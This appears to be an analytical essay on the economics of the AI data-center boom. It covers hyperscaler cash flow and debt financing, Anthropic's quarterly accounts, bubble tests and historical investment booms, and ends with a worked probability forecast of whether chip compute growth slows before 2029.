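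AI has also pushed up share prices, and shareholders spend more when they feel richer. Adding this effect brings the total to about 0.6% of GDP. Some of the extra demand displaces other activity, because the Federal Reserve keeps interest rates higher to control inflation. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

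These figures leave out any productivity gains from using AI. Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large", and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also finds only small effects so far.

### How companies pay for it

Until recently, hyperscalers could pay for data centers with the cash from their existing businesses. Epoch AI found that from the second quarter of 2023 to early 2026, their capital expenditure grew about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, grew only 23% a year. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 and be about 38% higher a year later (1.70/1.23 ≈ 1.38).

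The crossover seems to have come on time. In the third quarter, free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and +$18.6 billion at Microsoft, according to the Chinese business journalist 王 (2026) in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. The total is about −$26 billion, which excludes Oracle, whose capital expenditure already exceeded its operating cash flow. A $5.2 billion European fine lowered Alphabet's figure.

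A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, because it pays for a data center upfront but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. It still has to cover the cash shortfall, though. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity and Amazon sold bonds.

Another source of funding is *private credit*, loans that investment funds make directly to companies. Aldasoro and colleagues found that these funds had lent over $200 billion to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing about ten years earlier. The funds charge these companies about the same interest as other borrowers, which suggests they see the loans as no riskier than average. But shareholders have priced AI companies for exceptional growth. Aldasoro and colleagues suspect that either the lenders underestimate the risk or the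 shareholders overestimate the profits.

Meta's Hyperion data center shows how a company can keep much of this debt off its books. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and the joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the project's cost. Meta will rent the site from 2029 on five successive four-year leases. If Meta leaves early, the owners will sell what it gives up, and Meta must pay any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price.

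Lenders are therefore relying on Meta's promise, but neither the future rent nor the guarantee appears on its balance sheet yet. Meta pays for this through higher rent, since the loan will cost over $5 billion more in interest than ordinary Meta bonds would have. Van Nieuwerburgh cites figures from the rating agency Moody's that put hyperscalers' lease commitments at about $970 billion, $660 billion of them off their balance sheets.

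### Anthropic's accounts

The hyperscalers rent much of their new capacity to a few AI labs, so they depend on those labs being able to pay. Anthropic published its third-quarter results on November 2, 2026, as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. Revenue was $17 billion, 47% more than in the previous quarter and about 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

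Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It mainly blamed computing power rented on short contracts, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year deals. The costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes.

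Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the same rate, but Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

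The later payments are the bigger risk. If the remaining $825 billion were spread evenly over the following nine years, Anthropic would owe about $92 billion a year. One more quarter of 47% growth would bring its revenue to about $100 billion a year, enough to cover the payments but almost nothing else. If its revenue stopped growing, it couldn't keep paying for long without new investors.

### What productivity gain would justify the spending

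In a June 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Wachter and Wachter infer from investment what companies must believe about AI. They assume that companies buy capital until another dollar of it earns just enough to cover its cost. In their model, the amount of capital companies want then rises in proportion to productivity, so if AI makes the sector three times as productive, companies want three times as much capital.

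The calculation starts with the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022. If equipment lasts four years, a quarter of it wears out annually, so this spending would maintain a stock worth $620 billion. Suppose productivity then rises by a factor of m before 2024. The companies replace what wears out in the first year and expand their stock to 620m at once, then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

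620 × (m − 1 + 0.25) + 3 × 0.25 × 620m = 2,452

The right-hand side is the five companies' total spending from 2024 to 2027, in billions of dollars. Solving the equation gives an m of about 2.7. If productivity rose by less than this, the companies would lose money on the investment.

The factor of 2.7 applies to the AI sector, which was only about 3% of the economy before the boom. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this jump would add about 5 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030. In other scenarios, one or two further jumps of the same size follow, and the gain reaches 58 points in the most extreme case. They give each further jump a 50% chance to express maximum uncertainty, not as a forecast.

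The value of m doesn't depend much on how long equipment lasts. The same formula gives 3.0 for a life of three years and 2.3 for six years. The result is somewhat sensitive to the spending figure for 2027, an estimate of $1.09 trillion that no company has confirmed. If spending stayed at the $755 billion forecast for 2026, m would be about 2.4.

A more important limit is that the calculation measures managers' beliefs, which can be wrong. For British railways in 1846, it would have implied a large gain in productivity just before the returns collapsed. Each company may also expect to win customers from the others. Wachter and Wachter try to address this by calculating a separate factor for each company, ranging from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. These factors imply that each company expects a large gain, but they don't show that all the companies can achieve one.

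### Reasons to expect a bust

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, warned of a possible bust. Its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) compares AI with the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom. In each case, a real breakthrough attracted more capital than the returns could justify, and the reversal led to a recession. However, the list includes only booms that ended badly. It omits the British railway boom of the 1830s, in which investors made money.

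BIS makes a stronger argument about competition. If companies expect only a few of them to dominate AI, each has a reason to outspend the others. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each wins a share equal to its share of total spending. Each does best by spending $16 billion if the others do the same. Together they spend $80 billion, and each makes a profit of $4 billion. If the market turns out to be worth only $50 billion, each loses $6 billion.

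In the same example, two companies would spend only $50 billion between them and break even in the smaller market. So having fewer companies building makes overspending less likely, but five are still enough to cause a lot of it.

Concentration is more dangerous on the customers' side. A few labs account for much of the demand, and some of their money comes from their suppliers. BIS describes chipmakers and hyperscalers buying stakes in labs, which then promise to buy chips or computing power from them. Microsoft's customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future business, 73% more than a year earlier. Such contracts are weaker evidence of demand if the customers need more investment before they can pay.

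Construction delays could also hurt investors. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. In the short run, delays make a glut less likely because less capacity opens. But borrowers owe interest even if a building isn't ready. Hyperion's loan has an interest rate of 6.58%, so each year of delay would cost about $1.8 billion in interest before Meta paid any rent. BIS adds that shortages lead companies to reserve capacity years ahead, which leaves them more exposed if demand is lower than expected.

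### Reasons to expect the boom to last

Customers are already paying for a lot of this capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue rose 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. Their combined cloud revenue was about $110 billion, 56% more than a year earlier. By contrast, revenue per mile fell in the late 1840s as railway companies built more track, and fiber companies relied on false traffic figures. But the four largest builders increased their capital expenditure by 84% over the same year, so spending is still growing faster than the revenue it has to produce.

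Compute also remains scarce. Anthropic wouldn't pay a large premium for short contracts if cheaper capacity were available. This is good evidence that companies haven't built too much yet, but weaker evidence about the data centers they are ordering now, which will open in 2027 or 2028. Shipping rents were also very high in 2007, and Greenwood and Hanson found that high rents predicted poor returns.

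Perhaps the best argument against a long bust is that demand for compute can adjust faster than supply. A lab with experiments waiting can use extra chips the same day, so a modest fall in price might clear a surplus. But the chips' owners also need revenue, and if rental prices fell by 30%, customers would have to use 43% more compute for the owners to earn as much as before.

Demand can also fall quickly. A company that pays for AI by usage can stop at any time, while Anthropic's commitments last for years. If investors lost confidence, labs would have less money to rent surplus chips just as those chips became cheap. A surplus caused by too much building would probably clear faster than one caused by a loss of funding.

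Investors have already become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on October 29 after it reported negative cash flow, though disappointing advertising sales contributed. Such pressure could make a bust less likely if it slows spending gradually, but it could also start one if lenders and shareholders all withdraw at once.

### Effects on the wider economy

Furman estimates that if the data center boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, economic growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. A slowdown of that size would not be a recession. Imports reduced the boom's benefit to the American economy, and they would also reduce the harm from a bust.

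The effect may be larger, because the model treats a bust as roughly the reverse of the boom. Aldasoro and colleagues found that growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after past investment booms. The BIS worries that losses on AI loans could lead private credit funds to lend less to small companies outside AI. Investors in some funds are already asking for their money back.

### What a bust would leave behind

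According to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, railroad tracks laid in the 1880s were still economically useful in the 1920s, and locomotives lasted 20 to 40 years. Companies were still adding traffic to late-1990s fiber a decade later. AI chips lose their value much faster, and Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates suggest that computing equipment makes up most of the cost of a 200-megawatt site.

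| Part of an AI data center | Cost | Share of total | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | $5.6 billion | 68% | About 4 years |
| Building and cooling | $2.2 billion | 27% | Decades, with refitting |
| Power connection and grid upgrades | $0.4 billion | 5% | Decades |

If the equipment loses a quarter of its remaining value each year, as in the NBER model, the $5.6 billion is worth $1.3 billion after five years. A bust that lasted as long as the American railroad slump of the 1870s would therefore waste most of what companies had spent on chips.

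How fast a chip loses value also depends on the market. Most chips still work after four years, but new ones do several times as much computation per watt. When electricity is scarce, owners have a good reason to replace old chips with new ones that make better use of the power. In a bust, companies would have spare power and little money for replacements, so they might keep using old chips for longer, even though they could charge very little for their use.

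The building and its power connection should hold their value better. They can still become outdated, since older data centers were designed for racks that use 5 to 10 kilowatts, while AI racks now use more than 100. But new transformers can take more than two years to arrive, so a site that already has power would be useful to anyone installing new chips. A bust could therefore make the next expansion faster, because companies could fill existing buildings instead of waiting for new ones.

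### How a bust would affect AI progress

A fall in investment would slow the growth of compute but probably wouldn't reverse it. If the computing capacity sold each year has been growing 2.5-fold, the latest year's chips make up 60% of all the capacity ever sold. If annual sales then halved, the total would still grow by 30% over the next year, compared with 150% if the boom had continued. The computing capacity in use would shrink only if sales no longer replaced the chips going out of use.

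Companies with cash could buy capacity cheaply, as Google did with fiber. Among the largest builders, Microsoft is in the best position to do so because it still generates more cash than it spends. For example, if Meta left Hyperion, a buyer could get the site for less than the contract's guaranteed minimum, and Meta would pay the difference.

Universities, startups and smaller labs could benefit by renting chips for less. Labs with long contracts might be worse off than these groups, because a lab that had agreed to today's prices for ten years would have to keep paying them while its competitors rented similar chips at a discount. The companies that secured the most compute during the boom could then have the least money for research.

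Such labs would probably cut compute for research before compute for serving customers, because serving customers brings in money immediately. Most research compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs, so much of the cut would fall on experiments. Projects that need years of funding before they earn anything would be especially vulnerable. These include labs without a product, such as Sutskever's SSI, and startups designing new kinds of chips, which would also have to compete with very cheap GPUs.

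The damage would depend on how well researchers can make up for lost experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's basic estimate is right, more careful thinking could replace many of them, and researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that save compute. If their frontier estimate is right, progress would slow by almost as much as the number of large experiments fell. Labs that rely on AI agents for some of the thinking could lose ideas as well as compute.

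## Whether these cycles can be forecast

Forecasting an AI cycle can mean predicting how much capacity will open in the next few years, when an investment boom will turn, or when someone will have an important new idea. Each is harder to predict than the one before. Companies have already ordered much of the capacity that will open by 2028, so forecasters can count it. They can study a few dozen past booms to predict when the current one will turn, but they get almost no warning of important new ideas.

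### Counting capacity before it opens

An analyst can forecast data center capacity by grouping projects by stage and multiplying the total at each stage by the share that usually opens on time. Suppose a region has 10 gigawatts under construction, 20 with land and a power connection but no construction yet, and 40 that companies have only announced. If 90%, 50% and 15% of these open on time, the forecast is 9 + 10 + 6, or 25 of the 70 gigawatts planned.

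Forecasts based on orders and construction work only as far ahead as the lead times. Chip orders show what will arrive within months, building sites show what will open within about two years, and turbine contracts show how much power a company could have in 2031. Order books also give a better upper limit than lower limit, because customers can still cancel their orders, but a turbine that nobody has ordered yet can't arrive next year.

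Parliament's approvals in the 1840s provided an unusually complete record of planned British railways, but companies had built only a little more than half of the approved mileage by 1852. The blogger othmaneerraki writes in *Clocks Without Hands* that about a third of the lines approved in 1846 were never built.

Cancellations make a forecast least accurate when they happen together. Suppose 40 projects of one gigawatt each have a 50% chance of opening. If they succeed or fail independently, the total will nearly always be between 14 and 26 gigawatts. If they all depend on the same lenders, so that 80% open when credit is easy and 20% when it isn't, the average is still 20 gigawatts, but the total will be about 32 or about 8. AI data centers are closer to the second case, since a few labs rent much of the new capacity and many builders borrow from the same kinds of fund. Similarly, GE's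 20 largest turbine customers all asked to reschedule in 2001.

### CSET's forecast of a slowdown

The best-known forecast of a slowdown in compute growth is *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), from the research center CSET. Lohn and Musser started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They extended that trend, calculated its cost at Google's rental prices for its AI chips, and compared the result with the cost of some of the most expensive projects in history.

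| Date on the trend | Cost of training the largest model | Comparable expense |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of Apollo, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | Over $20 trillion | The whole US economy |

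Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might have broken already.

The first of their three reasons was cost. The second was the supply of chips, since by the end of 2025 the trend would have required every AI chip in every data center to work on one model for three years. The third was the difficulty of making many processors work together. One of the largest models of 2021 ran on 4,480 GPUs, and each copy filled 280 of them. Lohn and Musser thought the resulting congestion between processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

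The trend did break. It had compute doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI puts growth since 2020 at about fivefold a year. If the old trend had continued, the largest training run would have reached about 4.5 × 10^29 operations by mid-2025. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used about 5 × 10^26, roughly 1/900 of that.

But scaling continued, and it would have been badly wrong to conclude from this that it was ending. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier. Growth may not even have slowed, because Sevilla and colleagues estimated that compute grew only about fourfold a year in the earlier period.

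None of the three obstacles stopped companies from building much larger models. At the prices Lohn and Musser used, training Grok 4 would have cost about $2.6 billion, which a large company can afford. They thought chipmakers had nearly exhausted the gains from less precise arithmetic, but chips have since gone from 16 bits per number to 8 or even 4. By February 2025 a single site, Colossus 1, had the computing power of 200,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI.

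Lohn and Musser's forecast mattered because it supported their advice that governments concentrate on attracting and training researchers instead of outspending rivals on compute. Training researchers may have been worthwhile anyway, but the case for prioritizing them over chips depended on compute soon becoming less important. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later repeated the suggestion that demand for the largest models was slowing.

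An exponential trend in compute must end, because it would eventually cost more than the world has. Calculating when that would happen doesn't tell us how fast compute will grow after the trend ends, which is more useful to know. Epoch AI tried to estimate that growth in its 2025 lead-time forecast, but the leading labs' spending has so far grown faster than it assumed.

### Crashes after steep price rises

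The economist Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on asset prices, says nobody has found a systematic way to identify bubbles in advance. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested this on American industries from 1926 to 2014. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of those cases, the shares then crashed, meaning they fell at least 40% at some point in the next two years.

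| Rise over two years, beyond the market's | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Fama was right about average returns, though. After these price rises, the industries did about as well as the market over the next two years, because the ones that didn't crash often kept rising. If half lose 40% and half gain 60%, the average return is 10%. Health companies' shares, for example, more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then gained over 65% a year for three more years.

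Even when a crash did come, prices peaked an average of six months after the industry first met the definition, so an investor who sold at once would have missed a 30% gain. A six-month error is small for someone deciding whether to start a data center, which takes about two years to build, but construction spending doesn't peak when share prices do. British railway shares, for example, peaked in 1845, and railway spending peaked in 1847.

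Crashes were also more likely when volatility had increased, when the price rise had accelerated, when companies were issuing many new shares, and when young companies' shares had risen more than old ones'. Heavy trading and fast sales growth didn't distinguish the American crashes from the other cases, so AI companies' revenue is weak evidence against a crash. Alphabet's share sale and Anthropic's planned one are more worrying, though two sales aren't enough to show that issuance is high across the industry.

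The 40 cases are also not all independent. Four of them were parts of the dot-com boom, such as software and computer hardware, and several others belonged to the boom of the late 1920s. With 40 independent cases, a crash rate of 53% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. If they amount to only 10, the margin is about 31 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 84%. Greenwood and colleagues allowed for this overlap in their statistical tests and found a similar pattern in other countries.

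In *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) repeated the exercise with data up to 2024 and with a separate set of industries from 1871 to 1938. Average returns after a boom were again unremarkable, and crashes were again more common than usual. But among industries that had doubled in a single year, further booms were more common too. They interpret a boom as mainly a sign that an industry has become volatile, which makes large moves in either direction more likely.

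For the stock market as a whole, there is much less data. In 65 months over 232 years, share prices had at least doubled from three years before. Ten of those months were followed within five years by a fall that erased the whole gain, and seven by another doubling. Because neighboring months belong to the same boom, those 17 results may come from only a few events. Goetzmann and colleagues say that precise odds from such data "should be treated as anecdote, not evidence".

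### What bubble tests find in AI shares

Another approach looks for a bubble's signature in the price itself. The usual test estimates δ in the equation

price today = δ × price yesterday + random noise

When δ is 1, the price wanders with no tendency to speed up, but when it is above 1, each rise tends to bring a larger one, which statisticians call explosive behavior. Repeating the test as new prices come in shows when the explosive period began and ended.

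*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reviews this test and several others. One fits prices to a curve that rises faster and faster, with wobbles that speed up as it nears a critical date. The curve has seven adjustable numbers, so the test can produce false alarms. Another compares a data center's revenue with its costs. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of equipment once, then pays $20 billion a year in running costs and owes its investors $10 billion a year. If the equipment's price is spread evenly over its life, the company needs $55 billion in annual revenue if the equipment lasts four years, or about $63 billion if it lasts three.

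Wang and Chen ran none of these tests, although people sometimes cite their paper as having tested AI for a bubble. They judged from other people's evidence that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They expect the bubbles to be mostly in private AI labs, speculative data centers and software companies with thin profits. They think the leading chip companies have better support because of their large revenues, but warn that customers may be ordering the same chips twice.

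In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) tested 12 companies' shares for signs of a bubble and found the strongest among chipmakers. They modified the usual method because it can mistake a jump in volatility for a bubble.

| What was tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 12 AI-related shares, 2022–2026, usual test | Bubbles in 11 |
| The same shares, modified test | Bubbles in 6 |
| Nasdaq index, 2020–2026, modified test | No bubble |

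Alphabet and the chipmakers TSMC and Micron were still in bubbles when the data ended in 2026. Even the modified test would flag about 10% of bubble-free shares, so one of the six could easily be a mistake.

For NVIDIA, the test detected the end of an acceleration in the share price rather than a crash. Sarkar and Wells date the bubble from November 2023 to September 2024, although a chart in the same paper gives January to August 2024. The shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, after the bubble had supposedly collapsed.

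A more basic objection is that a new technology can make prices explosive without any bubble. If investors learn that profits will grow quickly for ten years, the price should rise sharply as that growth approaches. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated markets in which a technology spread and nobody speculated. The usual test detected a bubble in 93 to 100% of them, depending on the price measure.

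They then used data on productivity, patents and investment in information technology to estimate how much of the rise in real share prices came from technology, and tested the remainder for signs of a bubble. They still found signs of one in the dot-com boom, from December 1999 to March 2000, but not in the AI rally of 2020 to 2025.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a bubble can itself cause companies to invest more in technology, and the adjustment then treats part of the bubble as justified. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their result limits how large a bubble could be but does not rule one out. The problem is especially serious for AI, where people worry that the investment itself is excessive.

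Good warnings of the dot-com crash would also have been hard to use. The adjusted test gave its signal about three months before prices peaked, which would have left very little time to act. The modified test of Sarkar and Wells puts the start of the bubble in April 1995, almost five years before the peak, so someone who acted then would have missed most of the boom.

### Five crashes out of five

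People often forecast from a list of famous booms. Suppose someone lists the canals of the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, American railroads around 1870, electrification in the 1920s and the dot-com boom, and notes that all five crashed. If something has happened s times in n tries, Laplace's rule estimates the chance that it happens next time as (s + 1)/(n + 2). That gives a 6/7, or 86%, chance that the next boom will crash.

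The rule assumes the five cases are a fair sample, but people remember these booms because they crashed. Suppose half of all booms crash, and people remember every crash but only a fifth of the booms that ended quietly. Then 83% of the booms they remember will have crashed. Adding one forgotten case, the British railway boom of the 1830s, which made money for its investors, lowers the estimate to 6/8, or 75%.

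Even a correct 86% would say nothing about when. Spread evenly over ten years, it is less than 9% a year.

The claim that oil has a cycle of 25 to 30 years has the same weakness. othmaneerraki attributes it to the financial writer Charles Gave, who looked at the ratio of American share prices to the price of oil. The ratio was lowest in the early 1920s, around 1950, in 1980 and around 2010, which gives only three intervals. Laplace's rule would give a 4/5 chance that the next interval also falls within 25 to 30 years, but Gave chose that range after seeing the first three.

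The dates are also approximate, so if two neighboring low points are each off by three years, a 30-year interval could be 24 or 36. The ratio also falls when shares are cheap, so the pattern may have as much to do with the stock market as with oil. The proposed explanation for the cycle is that new oil takes many years to reach the market, but this is weaker now that companies can drill a shale well within months. The next low point is due between about 2035 and 2040, so testing the pattern once more will take a decade. Claims about 50-year waves of innovation are even harder to check.

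### Why trends are easier to forecast than breakthroughs

According to another CSET report, AI has historically alternated between surprising breakthroughs and droughts, but researchers can now predict fairly well how much a model will gain from more investment. This is partly because progress is steadier when it comes from many small discoveries than when it comes from a few large ones. Suppose methods improve through an average of 100 small discoveries a year, each worth 1%. The number will usually be between 90 and 110, so the yearly gain will usually be between 2.4- and 3-fold. If the same average progress came from an average of one large discovery a year, each worth 2.7-fold, 37% of years would have no discovery and no progress, and 26% would have two or more discoveries.

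Some breakthroughs start trends that forecasters can then extend. The transformer was a single idea, but its advantage grew with the size of training runs, so the benefit arrived gradually over many years. A forecaster in 2019 could have extended that trend without expecting any new idea, but this wasn't possible in 2016 because the transformer hadn't been invented yet.

When nobody has had an idea yet, forecasters can usually estimate only how often such ideas appear. Suppose a principle as important as the one Sutskever is looking for turns up at random, once every ten years on average. There is then a 10% chance of finding one within about 13 months and a 10% chance of waiting more than 23 years. If AI researchers triple the rate of discovery, those figures fall to about 4 months and 7.7 years, but the later date is still about 22 times as far away as the earlier one.

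Past discoveries don't help much in predicting the timing of these cycles. Silverberg and Verspagen found no regular interval between bursts of basic innovations, and even in Matsuyama's model, which has no random element, the length of an invention phase can be unpredictable.

### A forecast that can be settled

A forecast is useful only if the forecaster states in advance what would prove it wrong. One testable question about AI cycles is whether, in any year from 2027 to 2029, the AI chips sold worldwide will have less than 1.5 times the total computing capacity of those sold the year before. Epoch AI's estimates could settle this in 2030. Yearly totals are better than quarterly ones because quarterly sales can dip while buyers wait for a new generation of chips.

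Growth was about sixfold in 2023 and has averaged 2.5-fold a year since, so it has probably not been below 1.5-fold in any of the last four years. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a starting estimate of (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 17%, for the chance that growth falls below 1.5-fold in 2027. If it doesn't, the chance for 2028 is 1/7, and if 2028 also passes without a slowdown, the chance for 2029 is 1/8. The chance of at least one slow year in the three is therefore 38%.

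If the computing power that a dollar buys improves by about 40% a year, capacity will grow less than 1.5-fold in a year only if spending on chips grows less than about 7%. If the improvement is 30%, the limit is about 15%. So forecasting such a slowdown requires predicting whether spending will be nearly flat for a year.

That looks unlikely in 2027. The five largest builders would spend an estimated $1.09 trillion that year, though no company has confirmed the figure. This would be about 37% more than in 2026, enough for capacity to grow about 1.9-fold. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI.

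The later years are riskier. Growing 2.5-fold a year would require spending on AI chips and data centers to rise about 1.8-fold a year, from roughly $1 trillion in 2026 to almost $6 trillion in 2029. Spending will almost certainly slow before then, and the builders already depend on outside money. It could slow gently and stay above the limit, but investment booms have often stopped abruptly, as when American telecommunications companies cut their capital expenditure by more than half between 2000 and 2002.

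| Year | Chance from the record | Adjusted chance | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 17% | 5% | Companies have already ordered much of the equipment |
| 2028 | 14% | 17% | Builders need lenders and shareholders |
| 2029 | 13% | 25% | Spending has to grow from a very large base |

Each figure is conditional on no earlier year being slow. The chance of avoiding a slow year is 0.95 × 0.83 × 0.75, or 59%, which leaves about a 40% chance that growth falls below 1.5-fold by 2029. The adjustments are judgments, and someone who trusted the builders' plans more could defend an estimate of 25%.

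Forecasters can calculate how much new evidence should change the forecast. For example, three of the five largest builders might cut their spending plans during 2027. If such cuts would happen in 60% of the futures with a slow year but only 15% of the others, seeing them raises the chance of a slow year from 40% to about 73%. If the cuts don't happen, the chance falls to about 24%. Other strong signs of a slow year would be cancellations of sites already under construction and falling rental prices for GPUs while new data centers keep opening. A drop in AI share prices would matter less unless it also cut off funding.

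One outcome won't show whether 40% was a good estimate. Checking that would require many similar events, each forecast at 40%, to see whether about four in ten happen. The AI boom won't produce enough independent cases by 2029.
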